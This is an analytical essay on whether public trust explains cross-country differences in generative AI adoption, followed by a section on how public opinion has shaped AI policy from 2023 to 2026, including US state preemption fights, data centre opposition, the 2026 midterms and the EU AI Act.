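Microsoft estimates that people in India, Indonesia and Thailand, who are hopeful about AI, use it less than people in France and the United States, who are worried about it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if trust led countries to adopt AI, but much of the reason is that the hopeful countries are poorer. A fair test therefore has to compare countries with similar incomes. It also has to allow for errors in the estimates, which are large for some of the countries that matter most to the comparison.

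### How Microsoft counts AI users

Misra and colleagues start with records of which Windows users visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They leave out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity a month, who may do most of their browsing on another device. They adjust for how many people have a computer, add an estimate of use on phones, and correct for people counted twice.

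Suppose 40% of a country's Windows users use AI and 75% of working-age adults have a computer. Then 30% of adults use AI on a computer. Suppose also that general web traffic suggests 24% use it on a phone. The method assumes that the two habits are independent, so 30% of the phone users (7.2% of adults) also use it on a computer. It therefore estimates that 30 + 24 − 7.2, or 46.8%, of adults use AI. But if everyone who uses AI on a phone also uses it on a computer, the true share is 30%. Misra and colleagues accept that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, though they expect the error to be slight.

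Some of the least reliable estimates of AI adoption are for countries where people are hopeful about AI. People in Nigeria and Ghana were among the most excited in Pew's 2026 survey, but Microsoft has too little data to measure either country separately. It gives them and ten other West African countries the same regional figure, 10.1%.

The data for China are a bigger problem. Misra and colleagues warn that their data there are incomplete, and their list of services leaves out Doubao, ByteDance's popular chatbot. They estimate that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI in the first half of 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, reported that 36.5% of the whole population used generative AI in June 2025. The official figure may be too high, but a gap that large can change China's place in a ranking of countries by AI use.

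### National figures for 2026

According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%, followed by Singapore, Norway, Ireland and France. The United States, which leads the world in developing AI, was 21st with 31.3%.

Microsoft released second-quarter figures in September. The figures for the UAE, Singapore and Thailand come from the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026), and France's comes from Rakt (2026), in *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA*. South Korea's comes from Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, and those for the United States and Japan come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

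| Economy | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The UAE's AI usage rate was 73.3% in the second quarter, as البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) confirms. IT之家 gives 70.1%, which is the first-quarter rate. The U.S. stayed at 21st in the ranking, but the share of people there using AI rose by 1.7 points, so MediaPost's headline, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, is true only of the rank.

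In a Bank of Korea survey of 16,342 employed people in August and September 2026, 66.5% said they used generative AI at work, up from 51.8% a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *AI adoption rises among South Korean workers but productivity gains are limited* (2026). *한국, AI 업무활용률 '최고'… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서* (송, 2026) gives the comparable American figure as 43%. Both percentages are higher than Microsoft's, partly because they leave out people without jobs, but the survey and the computer records both show that South Koreans use AI more than Americans do.

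### Microsoft's argument about trust in the UAE

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) presents the UAE as a country where early trust in AI made adoption easier. The government appointed the world's first minister for AI in October 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and began using AI in public services, so residents were already familiar with AI when chatbots arrived. As evidence of trust, Microsoft cites Edelman's 2025 survey, in which about 67% of people in the UAE trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

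Microsoft adds that Western European countries also averaged 32%, which seriously weakens its argument. Norway, Ireland, France and Spain come right after the UAE and Singapore in its ranking. If Western Europeans trust AI no more than Americans do, trust can't explain why nearly half of French working-age adults use it but less than a third of Americans do.

It is also uncertain whether trust came before adoption. Edelman surveyed people almost two years after ChatGPT's release, when many in the UAE were already using chatbots. Microsoft says that the government's approach built trust "through demonstrated outcomes", with AI that worked in everyday transactions. By that account, at least some of the trust came after people had used AI.

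The UAE is also unusual in that most of its residents are foreigners, many of whom moved there for work, and it offers special visas to attract AI specialists. Kuwait, another wealthy Gulf monarchy, had an adoption rate of only 21.1%. Comparing trust in the UAE and Kuwait would be a better test than comparing trust in the UAE and the United States.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells AI software and computing power, has a large stake in OpenAI, and puts its investment in the UAE at $15.2 billion for 2023 to 2029. A press release carried by Zawya promoted the UAE as the first economy to pass 70%. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and an American company has little obvious reason to rank the United States 21st. But Microsoft benefits from a ranking that shows most countries falling behind, and from the idea that governments should build public trust in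 its products.

### A worked comparison of twelve countries

We can test the link between attitudes and adoption by comparing Microsoft's first-quarter figures with an Ipsos survey from late 2021. The survey predates ChatGPT by a year, so using chatbots can't have affected the answers. Ipsos asked whether people agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. This measures opinion of AI rather than trust in it, and the online samples made poorer countries look more favourable to AI than they were.

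The table shows the six most populous high-income and six most populous middle-income countries that appear in both sources. It leaves out Russia, where Microsoft's data are especially thin. Choosing countries by population avoids cherry-picking.

| Country | Favourable, late 2021 | Use AI, early 2026 | Ranks (opinion, use) | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High income** | | | | |
| Italy | 50% | 30.2% | 7, 5 | 4 |
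| Japan | 42% | 22.5% | 8, 7 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 38% | 42.2% | 9, 2 | 49 |
| Germany | 37% | 31.1% | 10, 4 | 36 |
| United States | 35% | 31.3% | 11, 3 | 64 |
| France | 31% | 47.8% | 12, 1 | 121 |
| **Middle income** | | | | |
| China | 78% | 16.4% | 1, 12 | 121 |
| India | 71% | 17.6% | 2, 10 | 64 |
| Mexico | 65% | 20.1% | 3, 8 | 25 |
| Turkey | 60% | 17.4% | 4, 11 | 49 |
| Brazil | 57% | 19.1% | 5.5, 9 | 12.25 |
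| South Africa | 57% | 23.1% | 5.5, 6 | 0.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Among the 12 countries, those that liked AI most in 2021 used it least in 2026. France ranked last for opinion and first for use, and China ranked first for opinion and last for use. The squared rank differences add up to 546.5, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − (6 × 546.5)/(12 × (12² − 1)), or −0.91.

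Income is an obvious confounder, since every middle-income country was more favourable than every high-income one. Ranking the countries separately within each income group removes most of its effect. The rank correlation between favourable opinion and AI use is then −0.77 among the six high-income countries and −0.64 among the middle-income ones, so there is still no sign that favourable opinion leads to greater use.

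These results are fragile. If the six countries were ordered at random, a correlation at least as strong as −0.77, positive or negative, would occur about one time in ten. Adding the next two high-income countries by population, South Korea and Spain, changes the correlation to −0.17. Including all 17 high-income countries in both sources, again without Russia, gives −0.51, but that group ranges in wealth from Chile to the Netherlands, which is almost four times as rich. Among the middle-income countries, replacing Microsoft's estimate for China with the official Chinese figure changes the correlation from −0.64 to +0.21.

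The sample is too small to rule out a modest positive effect of attitudes on adoption. But attitudes seem unlikely to be the main cause, because a strong effect should have produced a clearly positive correlation in at least one of the income groups.

AI use is also not clearly growing faster in the hopeful countries, as it could if they were catching up from a low level. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, users per head grew by an average of about 20% in both groups. In percentage points, the sceptical rich countries gained more, at an average of 5.4 points compared with 3.2.

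A survey published in 2025 by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that people in emerging economies both trusted AI more and used it more. In those economies, 57% of people trusted AI and 72% of employees used it regularly at work, compared with 39% and 49% in advanced economies. But the survey used online panels with a disproportionate share of educated city-dwellers. The result may show that office workers in Lagos or Mumbai are keener on AI than those in Berlin, but it is weak evidence of how many Nigerians or Indians use AI.

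### Income, jobs and better products

Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' income and AI use, so income can account for about two-thirds of the variation in countries' ranks. That leaves about a third for everything else, including attitudes and measurement error.

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a similar result for its own product. Its index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with a score of 1 uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. A country with 1% more income per head scored about 0.7% higher, which implies that a country with twice the income would score about 60% higher. Anthropic listed trust as one possible reason for the remaining differences, along with internet access, regulation and the mix of jobs, but didn't test any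 of them.

Low income limits AI use partly by keeping people offline. Misra and colleagues estimate that about 10% of working-age people in Pakistan used AI, but 33% of those with internet access did. Across the 15 economies with the least internet access, AI users averaged 23% of the connected population, compared with 20% elsewhere. They conclude that the main obstacle in those 15 economies is access, not lack of demand. That is plausible, but their method always treats a country's computer ownership as above zero, however few computers it has. This could inflate the estimates for the poorest countries, and dividing by a small online population would magnify the error.

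Employers seem to help explain why AI use differs among rich countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and colleagues, compared surveys of workers and firms in Europe and the United States and found that American workers used AI considerably more. Differences in the workforce and the types of firms accounted for an important part of the gap. AI use was also closely linked to how firms managed their staff and whether they encouraged staff to use it. An employee whose manager pays for an AI account and expects her to use it can do so without trusting the company that made it.

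Better products can raise use quickly. South Korea's adoption rate rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft attributes much of the early growth to AI models getting better at Korean. A model once used in the free version of ChatGPT scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam, whereas GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. In April 2025, a craze for turning photographs into pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli also introduced millions of South Koreans to ChatGPT. Misra and colleagues found that the share of working-age people in China using AI rose from 8% to 20% in the months after DeepSeek released a free and capable chatbot in January 2025.

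Trust in AI is unlikely to have more than doubled in China in those few months. But attitudes may have affected how people responded to the new products. South Koreans were already among the least worried people in the world about AI in early 2025, before most of the growth. A more suspicious public might have ignored the same improvements. Researchers could test this by comparing countries whose languages AI models began to handle well at about the same time, to see whether use grew faster where people were more trusting.

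### Does use create trust?

Gallup's international study of September 2026 found that people who use AI every day trust it more than other people do. Yet people in several Western countries where AI use was high were also among the most worried about it.

Within each country, AI users can be more trusting of AI than non-users, even if the country with more users has less trust overall. In a hypothetical rich country, 40% of people use AI, and 50% of users but only 20% of non-users trust it, so 32% of the population trusts it. In a hypothetical poorer country, only 15% use AI, but 70% of users and 50% of non-users trust it, so 53% of the population trusts it. Something other than use must explain the difference between the two countries, such as fear for office jobs or different memories of economic growth.

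Gallup's comparison of individuals also can't show whether trust came first. In the 2023 British experiment, giving some people ChatGPT for a few tasks made their opinions more favourable, so using AI probably explains at least some of the difference between daily users and everyone else. People who already trusted AI are also more likely to become daily users.

American data are a problem for both explanations at the national level, because AI use rose while trust fell. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the share of Americans using AI rose from 26.3% to 33%. Over roughly the same period, confidence in large technology companies fell in Gallup's surveys, and the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose slightly in Pew's.

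Age groups show a similar pattern. Americans under 35 have the least confidence in large technology companies, but they are much more likely than older people to use chatbots. In 2025 Pew found that 58% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. A student may use a chatbot for help with an essay even if she dislikes the company that makes it, just as people who distrust Facebook still use it to keep in touch with relatives.

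### France, Norway, Japan and India

France looks like the strongest case against the idea that trust drives adoption. Its public was the least favourable of the 28 that Ipsos surveyed in 2021, yet Rakt reports that it reached fourth in Microsoft's ranking in mid-2026. It is also far ahead of Germany, which is richer.

Other measures of French use are much lower, however. On Anthropic's index, France scored 1.94 and the United States 3.62, so Americans used Claude almost twice as much relative to population. Bick and colleagues also found that Americans used AI more at work than Europeans did. France's high rank may therefore be partly a result of Microsoft's method. Even so, a lower rank for France would not support the trust explanation, because the United States would then be ahead, and its public is at least as worried. Under either ranking, one of the world's more sceptical publics uses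 AI a great deal.

General trust explains little of Norway's lead over Sweden, Denmark and Finland in AI use. Swedes, Danes and Finns, like Norwegians, are known for trusting each other and their institutions, yet Microsoft's first-quarter figures were 48.6% for Norway, 36.1% for Sweden, 31.2% for Denmark and 29.5% for Finland. Some of the difference may not be real. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 56% of Norwegians and 48% of Danes had used generative AI in the past three months, a proportionally much smaller gap. Microsoft pulls its estimates towards the world average where few people share their data, and this could have lowered Denmark's figure more than Norway's.

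The Japanese were more favourable to AI in 2021 than the British, Germans, Americans or French, but Japan had the lowest adoption rate of the six high-income countries in the table. Its adoption rate recently rose by about a third in less than a year, which Microsoft attributes to better Japanese-language models and new national policies. Recent models score over 90% on Japanese professional exams, up from about 51% for earlier ones. If low trust had been the main obstacle, better models should have made less difference.

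Still, South Korea also had to wait for better models, and it has a similar income per head and a public that isn't very worried, yet by mid-2026 its adoption rate was 16 points higher than Japan's. People who aren't worried about AI may still not use it if they aren't interested. In the 2021 survey, 62% of South Koreans thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42% of Japanese, so enthusiasm could explain part of the gap. This gives some support to the weak form of the claim, though it is a comparison of only two countries.

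India's AI adoption rate of 17.6% is high for a country with an income of about $2,500 per head, though it looks low for one where 89% of people trust their government to regulate AI. Four countries with nearly the same income had lower rates: Côte d'Ivoire (13.1%), Nicaragua (11.8%), Bangladesh (7.8%) and Cambodia (5.7%). Favourable attitudes might have helped India, and comparing it with these countries is a fairer test of the trust explanation than comparing it with France.

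India also has a large software industry and many people who read English, the language that AI models handled best at first. Other poorer countries where many people speak English also have relatively high adoption rates, including the Philippines (20.1%) and Jamaica (24.0%). Bangladesh is also evidence against attitudes being the main reason for India's adoption rate. It was among the countries with the most favourable average opinion of AI in the World Values Survey, but its adoption rate was less than half of India's.

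### Firms, hospitals and governments

Trust may affect the use of chatbots less than the use of AI that requires several groups to cooperate. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, without telling anybody, and stop if it isn't useful. But a hospital that wants software to read scans needs doctors who will work with it, patients who will let it use their records, and managers who will accept the blame for mistakes. Any of these groups can stop the project.

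Countries rank quite differently on AI use by firms than on use by individuals. In Eurostat's 2024 survey of businesses with at least ten employees, 27.6% of Danish firms used AI, the highest share in the EU, compared with 9.9% in France and an EU average of 13.5%. In Microsoft's ranking of use by individuals, France is near the top and Denmark is well behind. Danish firms might find it easier to adopt AI because employees and unions trust employers more, but Danish firms are also better digitised, and nobody seems to have separated the two explanations. Firms may gain little from AI even where most workers use it. In South Korea, for example, Telecompaper reports that productivity gains have been limited.

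The evidence that distrust can stop adoption is clearer in health care. In 2013 the English health service announced care.data, a scheme to collect family doctors' records in a national database for research and planning. Patients and doctors objected to the lack of explanation and worried that companies would get the data. More than a million people opted out, and the government closed the scheme in 2016. Medical AI needs the same kind of data. If enough patients withhold their records, a system can become less accurate for everyone, whereas a patient who refuses to use a chatbot affects only herself.

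South Korea shows that a country enthusiastic about AI can still reject it in a public institution. In March 2025 its schools began using AI textbooks, which adjust lessons to each pupil, in mathematics, English and computing. Many parents and teachers objected to more screen time, factual errors and extra work. In August the National Assembly removed the books' status as official textbooks, which left each school free not to use them. Party politics influenced the decision, since the textbooks were the previous government's project and a new president had taken office in June. During the same months, South Koreans were taking up ChatGPT faster than people in almost any other country.

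Governments don't always need the public's trust before they adopt AI. The UAE put AI into public services years before most residents had an opinion of it, and it has no competitive national elections in which they could object. In democracies, trust probably affects what schools, hospitals and welfare offices can do with AI more than it affects how many people use chatbots. Data on adoption by public institutions are too patchy to test this across countries, and the most detailed rankings still measure how many individuals use AI on their computers.

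## How public opinion has constrained AI policy since 2023

A government can put AI into its offices before most people have an opinion of it, but keeping an unpopular policy in place is harder. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that rules that match what citizens want are more likely to be obeyed and to last. If so, an election or a serious accident may end a permissive AI policy that the public dislikes. The history of nuclear power only partly supports this argument. Italy ended its nuclear programme after voters turned against it in 1987, but Germany closed its last reactors when most Germans thought that was a mistake.

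### Opinion as a thermostat

Political scientists call policy responsive when it follows changes in public opinion. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien argued that opinion also responds to policy, much as a thermostat calls for heat in a cold room and stops once the room is warm. In its simplest form, the model is:

R = P* − P

The public's demand for more of a policy (R) is the gap between how much it wants (P*) and how much it has (P). Suppose voters want AI rules with a strictness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the present rules are at 20, so R is 40. If the government closes half the gap each year, the rules rise to 40, then 50, then 55. Demand for stricter rules falls from 40 to 5, although nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be. If the government ignores public opinion, the gap stays at 40.

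Pollsters usually measure how much regulation people want relative to what they already have. In 2025 Pew found that 58% of Americans worried more that their government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. That could mean Americans want very strict rules, or that they want moderate ones and have few. Europeans who want the same rules might seem less keen on regulation because they already have more of it.

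Wlezien found this pattern in American defence spending and, less consistently, in social spending. AI rules are harder for the public to follow than budgets. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, when the EU was still negotiating its AI law. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and, consistent with the model, on whether they thought the EU's plans were adequate. But awareness of the plans depended mainly on whether people looked for information about AI. If most voters never hear of a new rule, passing it won't reduce their demand for regulation.

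### Organised interests and salience

A company that stands to lose billions from a law will hire lobbyists, while a voter who mildly favours the law may never write to a legislator about it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002 to test whether this gives organised interests more power than public opinion. Once they accounted for what well-off people and interest groups wanted, the average citizen's wishes had almost no separate effect on policy.

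Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same proposals, however, and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of them. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. Average citizens therefore often get what they want, though perhaps because richer people want it too.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business has most power when few people are watching, which he calls "quiet politics". Public opinion is more likely to constrain policy on salient issues, where voters notice a decision, know whom to blame for it and care enough to change their vote. A data centre planned across the road from voters' homes meets all these conditions, while a rule about how AI companies report safety incidents rarely does. We should therefore expect opinion to affect some parts of AI policy much more than others, even if people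 tell pollsters they feel equally strongly about all of them.

### What people want from AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, chose one proposal from each pair and rated both. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This randomization let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

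Safety mattered most to people, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for who wrote the rules and at what level. It somewhat understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety over innovation roughly 60% of the time.

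| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
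| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |

Trust in technology firms had no significant link with support for regulation, which suggests that suspicion of AI's makers wasn't what led people to demand rules. Trust in government and left-right ideology didn't predict support either. Support was higher among people who saw AI as risky and among those who knew more about it.

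Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to companies, is the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. They are probably right about the direction of opinion. But respondents were not told of drawbacks to the proposals, such as higher prices or jobs moving abroad, and they rated even the less popular features above the midpoint. People who approve of nearly any proposal for regulation may not punish a government that fails to pass one. Highly educated, high-income professionals also put less weight on safety than other people did, and politicians may hear from them more often.

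The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports what people in its member countries expect from governments' own use of AI. In a 2025 survey, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes. The OECD counted answers of 6 or more as confident.

| Expected result of government AI | Confident |
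|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35% of people were not confident on any of the six questions, and the OECD calls them "very skeptical". That label is too strong for some of them, because the group includes anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" to every question. About a quarter of people gave one of those answers on each question.

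People who trusted their government were more positive about its use of AI, but countries with higher trust were not more positive overall. In Norway, Estonia and Ireland, more than 40% of people were not confident of any item on the list, while South Koreans and the Swiss were notably more positive. The best predictor of a positive view was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately.

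Scepticism hasn't stopped governments from using AI. The OECD examined 200 government uses and found that the largest group was in designing and delivering public services, where people are most hopeful about the technology. Officials may have chosen these uses because the public accepts them, or because answering routine questions is easier to automate than judging a criminal case.

### The Senate vote and the federal attempts to override the states

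In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known about the AI provision and would have opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

American opinion of AI is unlikely to have changed much in six weeks, but many more people had heard of the ban. Parents' groups, musicians and conservative activists campaigned against it, and polls commissioned by its opponents found that most voters opposed it too. This fits the theory of quiet politics. But 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected, and state officials had their own reasons to, since the ban would have taken away their powers. The vote margin also exaggerates the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led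 the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

Republican leaders tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill late in 2025 and failed again. On 11 December, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, so the order went against the views of a large majority.

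Even so, the order made concessions on issues that voters were following. It called for a national law that would override state laws but preserve state rules on child safety and most of those on data centres. Public opinion seems to have affected which state rules the White House opposed more than whether it opposed state rules at all.

### State laws on advanced AI

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut them down, and face lawsuits if they caused serious harm. Supporters of the bill published polls in which most Californians favoured it. The state's Chamber of Commerce published one in which more people opposed it than supported it, after telling respondents that small start-ups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars. Few voters knew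 enough about the bill to question how either side's poll described it, so Newsom could veto it with little political risk.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order, but only once legislators had agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

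Both states therefore passed laws that most people seem to have wanted, in forms that the industry could accept. Public opinion may have made it hard to do nothing, while companies had more influence on the details. After the veto, Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice, and the 2025 law follows many of their recommendations. Nobody has shown that either governor acted because public opinion had changed.

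### Local opposition to data centres

Opposition to data centres has had a much clearer effect. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), from a research project run by an AI security company, describes more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing a moratorium. Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026) reports that the number of opposition groups doubled to 833.

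TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* is the source for the second-quarter 2026 figures. The third-quarter figures come from Relae, which counts cancellations, as reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Period | Counted by | Outcome | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
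| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae's 16 cancellations can't be compared with the earlier figures, which include delayed projects that may still go ahead. By Relae's count, cancellations more than doubled from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

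The fall from 75 projects to 45 doesn't necessarily mean that opposition weakened, because a project isn't counted if its developer avoids places that restrict data centres. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that state and local governments increasingly impose such restrictions before anyone proposes a data centre. New York has announced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, and Cleveland has paused new standalone ones.

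Decisions about data centres follow public opinion more closely than any other part of American AI policy, but that opinion is only partly about AI. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters worry about water, electricity, noise and land use. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and admires its makers might still vote against a data centre next door. Payment doesn't seem to overcome this opposition. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired.

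Local refusals may move data centres elsewhere more than they reduce the number built. Early in 2026, four of the largest American technology companies planned to spend around $650 billion that year, much of it on data centres. A company that one county turns away can try another county or another country. The refusals work mainly by causing delay, as the West German court cases against nuclear reactors did, and they would slow AI development only if enough places refused at once.

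### AI in the November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Trapnell reports that they chose bans or restrictions in all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected additional reviews of industrial projects. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) cites a count by the group Humans First, in which voters favoured limits in 46 of 47 measures.

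The 40 out of 41 result overstates national hostility to data centres, because people rarely organise a vote where nobody objects. Some of the measures were also only advisory. But a poll the month before found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres, so opposition in Ohio extended beyond the places that voted.

It is harder to tell whether data centres decided any of the larger races. Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers". Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, finds that winning Democrats in Texas, from the Senate race down, included the issue in their platforms. James Talarico, the state's new senator,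 wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres.

The Humans First analysis found that Republican counties with data-centre projects swung away from the party. But the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and many counties without data centres will have swung too. A fair test would compare counties with and without projects that were otherwise alike. A report in *The Daily Yonder*, linked in McLaren's article, found mixed effects in rural counties.

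AI companies and their investors also spent heavily. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. By late October the super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

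White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. This is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, partly because more than $64 million of the money came from cryptocurrency companies and went into the Ohio Senate race. Most Republicans backed by either AI network also lost, including those supported by the network that wants stricter rules, so a national swing to the Democrats explains many of the results.

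The contest most clearly about AI regulation was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The spending against him may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, did not oppose regulation and had also campaigned on AI safety.

The elections can't have changed federal law yet, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. Some leading House Democrats have already called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Neuman (2026), in *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics*, describes opposition across party lines, so some Republicans may find it hard to vote against a moratorium.

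### Trump's change of tone

On 14 September 2026 Trump rejected calls for stronger AI rules and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Two weeks later he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of their technology (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" that autumn (财联社, *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI*, 2026).

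Days after the elections, Trump told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," and said he was open to working on them with Democrats. He added that rules must not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

The timing suggests that the elections influenced Trump, and a president facing a Democratic Congress has an obvious reason to sound cooperative. But the change was smaller than these quotations suggest. On 13 September, the day before Trump dismissed the calls for regulation, Ingham reported in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (2026) that Trump thought guardrails could be added. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just urged the industry to pace itself, so warnings from the industry's own leaders may have influenced Trump as much as voters did.

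On 19 November Trump spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He announced no new rule, and news organisations disagree about a crucial word in his remarks. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist regulation" in the same sentence, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also interprets him as opposing international rules. If he said "robust", he largely withdrew what he had told CBS, but if he said "globalist", he could still accept American guardrails while refusing foreign ones.

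Trump's voters give him some reason to put the race with China first. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The investor Michael Burry, quoted by 财联社, thinks Trump can't allow a slowdown because AI construction is supporting the American economy. Burry is known for betting against booms and has no inside knowledge of Trump's reasons, but this would explain why Trump's language changed more than his policy.

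### The European Union's AI Act and its delays

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, when few voters were thinking about AI. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants.

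The Act fits European opinion well. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of respondents said that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Lundgren and Tallberg find that the EU's approach comes closest to what people in the seven countries they studied want. But since the Commission wrote the proposal before most people were paying attention, public opinion probably did more to sustain the Act than to prompt it. Arguments about ChatGPT did affect the final text, which gained rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

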